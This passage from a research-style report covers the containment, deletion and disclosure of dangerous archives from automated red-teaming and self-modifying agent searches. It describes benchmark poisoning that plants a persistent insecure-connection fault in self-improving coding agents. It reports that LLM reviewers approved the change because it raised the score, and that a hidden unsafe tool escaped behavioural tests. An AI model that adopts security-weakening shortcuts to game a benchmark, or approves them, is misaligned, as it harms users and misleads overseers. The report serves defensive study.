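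Re-testing keeps the most members, but any flawed agent the test misses stays in the archive. If the test catches each flawed agent 90% of the time, the chance that it misses at least one of J, L and Q is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. In a large archive with 100 flawed descendants, it is practically certain to miss at least one.

Rollback doesn't depend on testing the descendants, but the operator has to know when the flaw first appeared. In a real archive, it would also discard every unrelated discovery the search had made since then. If nothing else changes, the search restarts from P with the same scores and incentives, and may produce another H.

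A sensible order is to quarantine all the descendants first, re-test them, and readmit those that pass. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes much the same for agent memory. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), the method withdraws everything derived from a deleted memory and republishes only what passes validation. Repaired items that depend on others must wait until those are available. The survey adds that this works only if the system has tracked which items were derived from which. A system that has condensed its memories into summaries may have destroyed those links, and a bare grid has the same problem.

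The need for such repairs is well documented outside niche archives. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, treats a deleted item's continuing influence as a distinct type of failure. In *SkillJack* (2026), a study of agents that turn past experience into reusable skills, 8 of 10 attacks that worked through such skills still worked after the records behind those skills were deleted.

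A descendant that behaves well in a test may still carry a flaw that nothing has triggered yet. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* cites a benchmark of 21 versions of skill-learning agents. All 21 wrote something unsafe into their stored skills, but only 15 still caused harm in a fresh session, so a tester who checked only that session would have missed the flaw in the other six.

### A fault that outlived its source

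The most direct evidence on self-modifying agents comes from Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*. They started from a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run. Thompson showed that a tampered compiler could put a hidden fault back into every new version of itself, even when someone rebuilt it from clean source code. Roesner and Kohno asked whether a coding agent that rewrites itself could keep a fault in a similar way.

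The experiments tested three systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, its successor Hyperagents, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always builds on its best version so far. All three attempt a set of programming tasks, then modify themselves based on the results. In these experiments, the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote itself new tools, while SICA and Hyperagents rewrote the instructions they give themselves.

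Each system evolved on one of two small benchmarks, one clean and one poisoned. The poisoned benchmark favored code that doesn't verify a website's identity, a security fault that lets someone intercept the connection. The attacker was assumed to control only the benchmark, not the agent or its language model.

Each evolved agent then attempted 10 neutral tasks three times. Nothing in these tasks called for the fault. For each run, the table shows how many of the 30 solutions contained it.

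| System | Language model | After the clean benchmark | After the poisoned benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 0, 0 | 30, 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 0, 0 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 0, 0 | 30, 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 30 |
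| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0, 0 | 30, 30 |

Roesner and Kohno tested the highest-scoring agent that carried the relevant tool or instruction. This agent was not always the last in its lineage, but in every run with insecure results, it was the one a user would have received.

Roesner and Kohno obtained their Darwin Gödel Machine results after changing the system's prompt. The original prompt tells the model that proposes improvements to look for general coding abilities and avoid fixes for particular tasks. In preliminary experiments with that prompt, the system produced no tools of the kind the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno therefore changed the prompt to encourage reusable tools for recurring problems, which an attacker in their scenario could not have done. The experiments do not show that a poisoned benchmark alone can corrupt the original system. They suggest that a prompt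 written to prevent overspecialization also gave some protection against poisoning, apparently by accident. The attacks on SICA and Hyperagents did not require such a change.

Judging members by behavior alone can miss unsafe tools in their code. In one run with gpt-oss-120b, the agent built a tool that produced insecure code by default but never used it on the neutral tasks, so its result of 0 out of 30 looked the same as a clean agent's. A reviewer would have had to read the code to find the tool, and a different language model running the same agent might have used it.

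The fault also appeared in tasks that did not resemble the benchmark. On five further tasks, where connecting to a website was only a small part of the work, the corrupted agents wrote insecure code in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions, while the unevolved agents wrote none.

Other faults appeared less reliably. Two more poisoned benchmarks, each tried on all three systems, led to insecure code in 30% to 100% of solutions. An attempt to plant a hidden way of extracting data mostly failed. It succeeded in 12 of 30 solutions in one run of the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, but a second run did not repeat the result.

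### Trying to evolve the fault away

Roesner and Kohno then took one corrupted agent from each system and let it keep evolving on each of four benchmarks. The first was the poisoned benchmark again, as a control, and the second was the clean benchmark. The third was CWEval, an existing benchmark that tests whether code is both correct and secure, to which they added a task on checking a website's identity. They designed the fourth with knowledge of the fault and made it penalize the fault explicitly. The table shows the number of insecure solutions out of 30.

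| Continued evolution on | Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean benchmark | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Benchmark designed for this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the poisoned benchmark had almost no effect. The clean benchmark no longer rewarded the fault but didn't penalize it either, so there was no pressure on the agents to drop it.

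The security benchmark's failure is more surprising, since one of its tasks tested for this fault. The corrupted tools and instructions took effect mainly when something mentioned secure connections, and that task did not. The agents therefore passed it about half the time without changing, so it put little pressure on the search.

The specially designed benchmark worked much better, but it removed the cause in only one system. The Darwin Gödel Machine built a second, secure tool but kept the insecure one and still used it sometimes. SICA rewrote its instruction to skip the check only when a task seemed to call for skipping it. All 30 of its solutions were secure, but the remaining exception could affect later tasks. Only Hyperagents deleted the instruction.

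Even that success applies only to the new agent. An archive that keeps every variant would still contain the corrupted ancestors, and the search could choose one as a parent again. Those ancestors therefore still need to be removed or quarantined, even after a clean descendant has evolved.

None of the four conditions involved a rollback, so its effect has to be inferred. The unevolved agents had written secure code and the language models never changed, so returning to the starting agent should have removed the fault completely. But the operator would lose every later improvement, and the fault would probably return if evolution resumed on the same benchmark.

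### The reviewers who approved it

SICA already has a committee of three language models review each proposed change before adopting it. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three reviewers explicitly supported skipping the check in every case, because skipping it raised the benchmark score. Their objections concerned complexity and testing.

In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent that proposed changes called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it. But the committee asked only for simpler wording, and the insecure instruction remained unchanged in the final agent.

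Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer, again using Qwen3.5-397B, and told it to veto anything that raised a security concern. In the first generation it approved the change, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail in the grading environment. Half of the later solutions on neutral tasks were insecure. In the second generation it objected that the proposal traded security for a better score, and all the solutions were then secure.

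The added reviewer knew about the benchmark and could weigh the score against the risk. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that the system enforces automatically, regardless of score, but they did not test one. An operator deciding whether to readmit a quarantined member could apply the same idea by hiding the member's fitness from the reviewers.

### How much the numbers can support

The contrast between 0 and 30 insecure solutions is too large and too consistent to be luck, and it shows that a poisoned benchmark can plant a lasting fault in some self-modifying agents. The results don't establish how often this would happen elsewhere, because Roesner and Kohno ran each combination only once or twice and chose this fault after others had failed in early trials. The comparison between systems is also uncertain because the systems did not all use the same models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from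 late 2025, and newer models may resist the fault better or exploit a flawed benchmark more skillfully.

The zeros are also uncertain. If all 30 solutions were independent, a result of 0 would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 10%, since 0.905^30 ≈ 0.05. But the solutions cover only 10 tasks, and if an agent always treated a given task the same way, there would be only 10 independent observations and the true rate could be about 26%. Continued evolution was run only once per system and condition, so the difference between 8 in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0 in the others may not reflect a stable difference between the designs.

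None of the three systems sorts its agents into niches. How a fault would spread through a niche archive, where weak but unusual descendants also survive, remains untested.

### Copies outside the archive

After dealing with the member and its descendants, an operator still has to find the copies. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists places where traces of a single memory can remain, including raw logs, summaries, search indexes, shared stores and audit records. *Always-On Agents* adds cached prompts and reports that deleted information has resurfaced when someone asked for it indirectly or under another name. These findings concern agent memory, but an archive of prompts or agents leaves similar traces.

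Backups are the most predictable problem. If an operator keeps them for 30 days, a deleted member survives in them for up to 30 days. Restoring a backup brings the member back, perhaps without its deletion marker if the markers were in the same backup. The operator should therefore store the list of markers separately, out of the agents' reach, and apply it again after every restoration.

The member's code may also survive in the log, in its children's code changes and in the prompts sent to reviewing models. If another company runs those models, it may keep its own logs. Caches don't last as long, but a running agent can keep using text it loaded before the deletion, so the operator should restart any process that has read the member.

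Removing a prompt's influence is harder once a model has been trained on the archive, because nobody can search the model's parameters for one prompt. Sometimes the influence is meant to last. The chatbot that Samvelyan and colleagues trained to refuse attacks would still resist them if the researchers destroyed every prompt. But a model trained to imitate corrupted coding agents could keep their fault in the same way.

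The most dependable remedy is to return to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the harmful members, then repeat the training without them. This requires a record of which models were trained on which version of the archive. Methods that try to remove the behavior from a finished model take less computation, but *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns that the behavior may seem to be gone and then return when someone rewords a request or trains the model further.

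To help keep their poisoned benchmarks out of other models' training data, Roesner and Kohno released only the programs that generate them, with prominent warnings. They kept the warnings out of the task files so that other researchers could repeat the experiments exactly.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* lists deletion receipts among the records a system should keep, because later decisions depend on knowing what the system removed. For files that other people or programs now use, the survey distinguishes copies the operator can correct, copies whose use the operator can revoke, and copies the operator can only report. A receipt for a harmful member could sort every known copy into these groups, give the expiry date of each remaining backup, and name anyone who holds a copy beyond the operator's control.

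## How should dangerous archives be stored, shared and disclosed?

When a search ends, its operator still holds the archive, the logs and perhaps a trained attacker. Virologists and malware analysts have kept dangerous collections for decades and have documented rules for doing so. Nobody appears to have published such rules for a niche archive, so this section's application of their rules is an inference. The main difficulty is that regulators wrote many of the older rules for physical objects, whereas anyone who can read a file can easily copy it and leave the original untouched.

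### Rules for dangerous pathogens

US law lists "select agents", which are viruses, bacteria and toxins that could severely threaten public health, such as smallpox, Ebola and ricin. A laboratory needs a certificate to possess, use or transfer a listed agent unless an exemption applies, according to *Select Agents and Toxins* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, as of August 18, 2026. A certificate lasts at most three years and covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities.

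Each laboratory must name a Responsible Official, whom the government approves after a security check. The official must be on site and have every storage and work area inspected each year. If the official leaves, the laboratory must tell the regulator immediately, and it can keep working with the agents only under an approved replacement.

Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories that accidentally find a listed agent in a patient's sample don't need a certificate if they transfer or destroy the agent within seven calendar days of identifying it. The limit is 30 days for two groups of toxins, and 90 days from receipt for samples that test a laboratory's competence. The hospital or laboratory must report the find and guard the agent against theft until it is transferred or destroyed. The operator of a search for medicines that accidentally produces a poison is in much the same position, and could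 adopt a similar deadline.

| Rule for pathogens | Does it work for an archive? |
|---|---|
| One named custodian, with an approved replacement | yes |
| Annual inspection of every storage area | yes, if it includes backups and old checkpoints |
| A certificate for one location | only if the operator counts every copy as a location |
| Seven days to transfer or destroy an accidental find | yes for by-products, but not for attack prompts that the operator means to keep |
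| Exemption for small amounts of some toxins | no |
| A test to confirm that destruction worked | only for copies the operator knows about |

The exemption for small amounts of a toxin doesn't work for archives, because one stolen prompt can be copied a million times. But even for exempt amounts, the sender must record who the recipient is and why they need the toxin, and a similar requirement would suit an archive well.

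Under the regulation for listed viruses, a laboratory can treat an inactivated virus as harmless only if it used a validated procedure and a test shows that nothing viable remains. An operator could similarly test a deletion by trying to recover the deleted archive member from a backup or the logs. The regulation also covers genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. By the same reasoning, an operator who deletes a prompt but keeps a model reply that contains it still has the prompt.

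Laboratories grade their rooms by biosafety level, from 1 to 4, with stricter containment at each level. An archive graded this way would need separate grades for reading its entries and for running them.

According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, a laboratory must report a theft immediately, even if it later recovers the agent. Such reports matter even more for stolen files, because the thief may have copied them before returning the drive.

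### The smallpox vials that nobody owned

On July 1, 2014, a US Food and Drug Administration scientist clearing out a shared cold room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland opened 12 cardboard boxes that weren't his. He found old glass vials, including one labeled as smallpox virus. The World Health Organization had declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 and recommended that only two laboratories in the world keep the virus.

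The agency's review, FDA (2016), counted 327 vials, six of them labeled as smallpox. According to Bernard's *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel to Review the 2014 Smallpox Virus*, investigators later confirmed the contents of those six. The labels dated the collection to roughly 1946 to 1964, but the building went up in 1968, so someone must have moved the vials there. The FDA review could not establish who had made them or when they arrived.

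The FDA had missed several chances to find the vials. In 1972, it took over the NIH division that occupied the building, but it did not make a complete inventory when smallpox was eradicated or when the select-agent program began in 2003. The scientist who found the vials had used the cold room since 1992 and remembered that there were already things in it then. According to The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*, an outside panel found that neither agency had made one person fully responsible for the room and its contents.

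The first response was slow. The scientist found the vials at about 12:30 p.m. and told a manager, who emailed a more senior manager because she was out of her office. The NIH official responsible for select agents did not hear about them until about 5:30. The senior manager then carried the box to another building, and the FDA later concluded that its staff had not followed the guidelines for packing and moving such material. An operator can avoid this sort of delay by deciding before a search starts whom researchers should call if they find something dangerous.

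Once the vials were in a secure laboratory, an electronic log showed that nobody entered it for almost six days. No comparable record existed for the previous decades, but the vials were sealed, and investigators found only one damaged. By contrast, if someone found an old archive of attack prompts on a shared drive without access logs, they could not tell from the files whether anyone had copied them.

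Officials eventually destroyed 211 vials, including all six labeled as smallpox, and kept 116 for research. The FDA now requires departing scientists to transfer or destroy their dangerous biological material. Each storage unit must have one person responsible for it, named on its label. The agency also searched places where it did not expect to find anything dangerous, introduced electronic inventories and planned unannounced audits. A research group could apply all these measures to its shared drives, where a folder of old checkpoints might be the equivalent of the forgotten boxes.

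### Malware and stolen exploits

Malware collections are a closer match because the dangerous items are already files. Analysts commonly keep samples in password-protected archives so that nobody runs one by accident. The password is often one that every analyst knows, since it isn't meant to prevent theft. Analysts run samples on isolated machines that they can wipe afterwards.

Inert packaging also makes sense for prompts, although a prompt does nothing on its own, because an AI assistant that indexes a shared folder might read a stored attack prompt and treat it as an instruction. Encryption prevents this as long as the assistant does not have the key.

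Analysts usually share sensitive findings within vetted groups. Many label them with the Traffic Light Protocol, which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. The labels range from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. An archive could use these labels, but they work only if recipients respect them, because they don't technically prevent sharing.

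Even an organization with great resources can lose control of a collection. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish attack tools that experts widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. In April 2017, it released tools that exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used one of the flaws to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals in Britain. Another destructive attack, NotPetya, followed in June.

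A stored prompt that works against a chatbot in public use is like an unreported software flaw. The longer the search's operator keeps it secret from the chatbot's developer, the more damage a theft could do. The operator should therefore set a deadline for reporting each such prompt to the developer. Once the developer has fixed the problem, the prompt is less useful to a thief but can still be used to check that the fix keeps working.

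### The 40,000 molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, uses AI to look for medicines for rare diseases. Before a Swiss security conference in 2021, Sean Ekins, its chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, wanted to show how someone might misuse such tools. Their software, MegaSyn, normally penalizes molecules it predicts to be toxic, but they changed it to reward toxicity instead.

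In less than six hours, the generative model MegaSyn proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. Its output raises the same questions about storage as the archive from a quality-diversity search, although MegaSyn isn't one.

The team decided not to narrow down the list or test any of the substances, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) reported that they kept the list encrypted on Urbina's computer, which had no internet connection. Ekins refused requests for a copy from White House officials and from scientists. He feared that chemists would look for the molecules that were easiest to make.

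The team also withheld details of the method from the published article, although reviewers could see them. According to Ekins's slides in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the editor and reviewers removed still more. Publication took five months, and the article came out by accident before anyone had told the team. An operator who needs other people to act before publication should therefore plan for the possibility that a journal might publish early.

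Deleting the list would not have removed the danger. The Verge quotes the article's acknowledgment that "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them", and Urbina told the outlet that someone with the right skills could repeat the work fairly easily. Keeping the list secret therefore gives limited protection, and withholding the details of the method may have mattered at least as much.

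Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, found the article too alarmist. She told Radiolab that a predicted molecule is a long way from a working weapon, and that scientists have often failed even to modify known agents. Urbina accepts that some predictions are probably wrong and that making the molecules would be a further obstacle. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but did not show that any of the new molecules was toxic.

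These doubts make the list both less dangerous and less useful to defenders. Radiolab describes the list as being kept for an emergency in which someone else recreates the molecules and starts making them. For this, the team might need only a keyed hash of each molecule, which would let them check whether a seized substance was on the list without keeping any readable designs. Hashing would require a standard way of writing each molecule. The hashes would also miss close variants, so the team would have to keep the designs if investigators needed to recognize variants too.

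Storing the list on one employee's computer also risks leaving no one responsible for it, as happened with the smallpox vials. If that employee leaves, someone else must take over both the file and its key, or destroy them.

In his slides, Ekins advises researchers to weigh the benefits and risks before they start, and to plan whether and how to share the results. He still asks whether his own team should have published. The operator of a quality-diversity search would have to do this planning before the first run, while they can still decide what the archive will store.

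### Redesigned toxins and tiered access

Refusing every request is harder to justify when other people need the data to protect themselves. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch orders for dangerous sequences. In Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project*, conducted entirely in computer simulations, researchers generated thousands of altered versions of known toxins and tested whether the software would detect them. Most of the redesigned toxins might have passed the screening, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*.

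Before publishing the study in *Science* in October 2025, the team spent ten months discreetly developing a patch and distributing it to DNA synthesis companies around the world. The contributors included people from two of these companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, so some of the businesses that needed the patch helped develop it.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers share their data and code through tiered access, run with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. The tiers are based on how hazardous the material is, starting with low-risk summaries. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.

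Unlike the MegaSyn arrangement, this gives a researcher with a good reason somewhere to apply, and the decision does not rest with the original team alone. It also has costs. Somebody has to pay for the committee for as long as the data remain dangerous, and capable researchers without a university or company behind them may struggle to qualify. An archive of attack prompts could use tiers like these:

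| Tier | Contents | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Open | method, category names and overall success rates | anyone |
| Registered | family trees, scores and general descriptions of tactics | researchers who have proved their identity |
| Reviewed | selected prompts | researchers with an approved purpose |
| Closed | full archive, model answers and trained attackers | the operator's own staff |

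Each approved copy creates another place from which the archive can leak. If *n* people hold copies and each has an independent probability *p* of leaking theirs in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1%, the chance of losing control of the archive within a year is about 5% with five holders and 39% with 50. Over five years, it rises to 92% with 50 holders. The value of p is invented, but the example shows why a careful committee can still lose control of an archive if it approves too many requests.

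The closed tier can still help outsiders if the operator tests their models and returns only the results. Urbina suggested something similar for toxicity models, citing OpenAI's practice of giving people access to its GPT-3 language model through a token it could cancel. For an archive, the tests would have to run on the operator's machines, because if a company ran them on its own servers, every prompt would be recorded in its logs.

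### Should anyone publish the archive?

Samvelyan and colleagues published the Rainbow Teaming algorithm in detail, along with excerpts from some of the prompts and a link to a website with more. They argue that criminals are less likely to use the method because of the computing it requires and because it is undirected, which makes it less likely to produce a prompt for a specific purpose, such as a fake news article about a particular person.

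Neither argument applies to a finished archive, which takes no effort to reuse. Anyone who has it could also adapt its prompts to a specific purpose by hand. Still, the method does poorly on specific requests, which suggests that an archive would not give an attacker everything they wanted.

Withholding an archive protects people mainly to the extent that the archive is hard to recreate. The MegaSyn list took less than six hours to produce, so publishing the full method would have been nearly the same as publishing the list. A Rainbow Teaming archive takes far more computing to recreate, so there was more reason to publish the method and withhold the prompts. Withholding them will protect people less as computing gets cheaper.

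| What the operator publishes | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Method | they can search for weaknesses in their own models | they can run the same search, at the full cost |
| Summary statistics | they learn which kinds of attack work, but cannot check the results | they learn where to concentrate their efforts |
| Redacted members | they can study the tactics | they get any tactics that the redaction leaves visible |
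| Full archive | they can check the results and train their models immediately | they get working attacks for free |

Redaction can easily remove the wrong part of an attack prompt. The harmful request is usually the most shocking part, but the wording that gets a chatbot to comply may be the part that is hard to invent. If that wording stays in, an attacker can supply the request, as with Mitra's published tactics. Under the select-agent rules, the government can exempt a weakened strain, but the rules apply again if anyone restores its virulence. An operator should likewise grade a redacted prompt by how dangerous it would be after an easy repair.

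Redaction works even less well for molecules, since removing the structure leaves little for another scientist to study. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* instead considers restricting the information in chemical datasets, because machine learning tools have made chemistry accessible to anyone with a computer and basic coding skills. An archive's operator might similarly publish only the harmless cells and the number of cells left out. The gaps would still show roughly where the harmful molecules lie, so the published version might also need broader categories.

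The best argument for publishing a full archive is that small developers could use it to defend their models. Few of them can afford to run such searches themselves, so secrecy could leave them exposed while large companies protect themselves. But attackers can use a public archive immediately, before any developer has had time to retrain its models. Giving the prompts to developers first would provide most of the benefit with less risk.

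Publishing the archive may be reasonable once its prompts stop working on current models. The operator should test this first and consider that people may still be using old downloadable models that nobody will update. Starting with the least revealing option is safest, because the operator can release more later but cannot take back a full archive.

### Telling other developers

Attack prompts often transfer between models, so an operator may hold attacks that work on other companies' products. The operator needs to tell those companies before disclosing the attacks publicly.

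Software security has an established procedure for this, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives companies 90 days. Some problems take longer to fix, and Microsoft's researchers spent ten months on their patch.

This procedure fits AI flaws less well because one attack may affect many developers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for the researchers who submit them, and a better system for sending each report to everyone the flaw might affect. Without such a system, an operator has to find the right contact at each company, and a small developer may never hear about the problem.

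A few representative prompts from the archive may be enough for a useful report, together with the model version, the date, the number of attempts and the success rate. The report should explain how the operator judged success, because a developer with a stricter judge might not reproduce the result. It should also give the planned publication date and name any other developers who know about the findings. The operator should encrypt the prompts and send them only after the recipient has confirmed who they are.

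Sending the same prompts to ten developers creates ten more copies that could leak. A neutral coordinator could reduce this risk by holding the prompts and testing each developer's model, much as IBBIS handles access to the toxin data. No organization appears to do this for quality-diversity archives.

It is also harder to tell when the problem is fixed. A software company can often correct the faulty code, but a chatbot may learn to refuse the reported prompts and still comply with new ones, as the retrained Llama 2 did. The operator and the developer should therefore agree in advance on a test, such as a maximum success rate in a fresh search of a set length.

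If an archive leaks before the developers have fixed their models, the operator should not wait for the agreed date but immediately tell every affected developer, including those not yet notified, which prompts were in the leaked copy. This requires an inventory of the archive and an access log.

### Content that is illegal to keep

In the United States, Britain and many other countries, merely possessing sexual abuse images of children is a crime, and these laws can also apply to images made by AI. A researcher's good intentions are generally not a defense. An operator without specific legal authorization should therefore never create a cell for such images.

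A search that attacks an image generator stores the images it gets back, so it could produce and save illegal material while looking for something else, even if the archive has no cell for it. The operator therefore needs to filter images before anything is saved. The usual advice to keep a harmful member as evidence does not apply to illegal images, because making another copy could be a further offense. If illegal material is found, the operator should stop the search, restrict access and follow legal advice on reporting and destroying it.

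These laws also make it hard to check whether a model can produce such images. In November 2025, the British government proposed a change that would let it authorize AI developers and child protection organizations to test models for this. Such an exemption protects only authorized testers working under set conditions.

The select-agent rules for biological hazards cover organisms, toxins and genetic material, and they define genetic material as molecules. A computer file that describes a toxin is therefore not a select agent, although export controls may limit who can receive some technical data. A laboratory may need a federal certificate to keep a toxin but not to keep a file with instructions for making it, so the file's protection depends largely on the laboratory's own rules.
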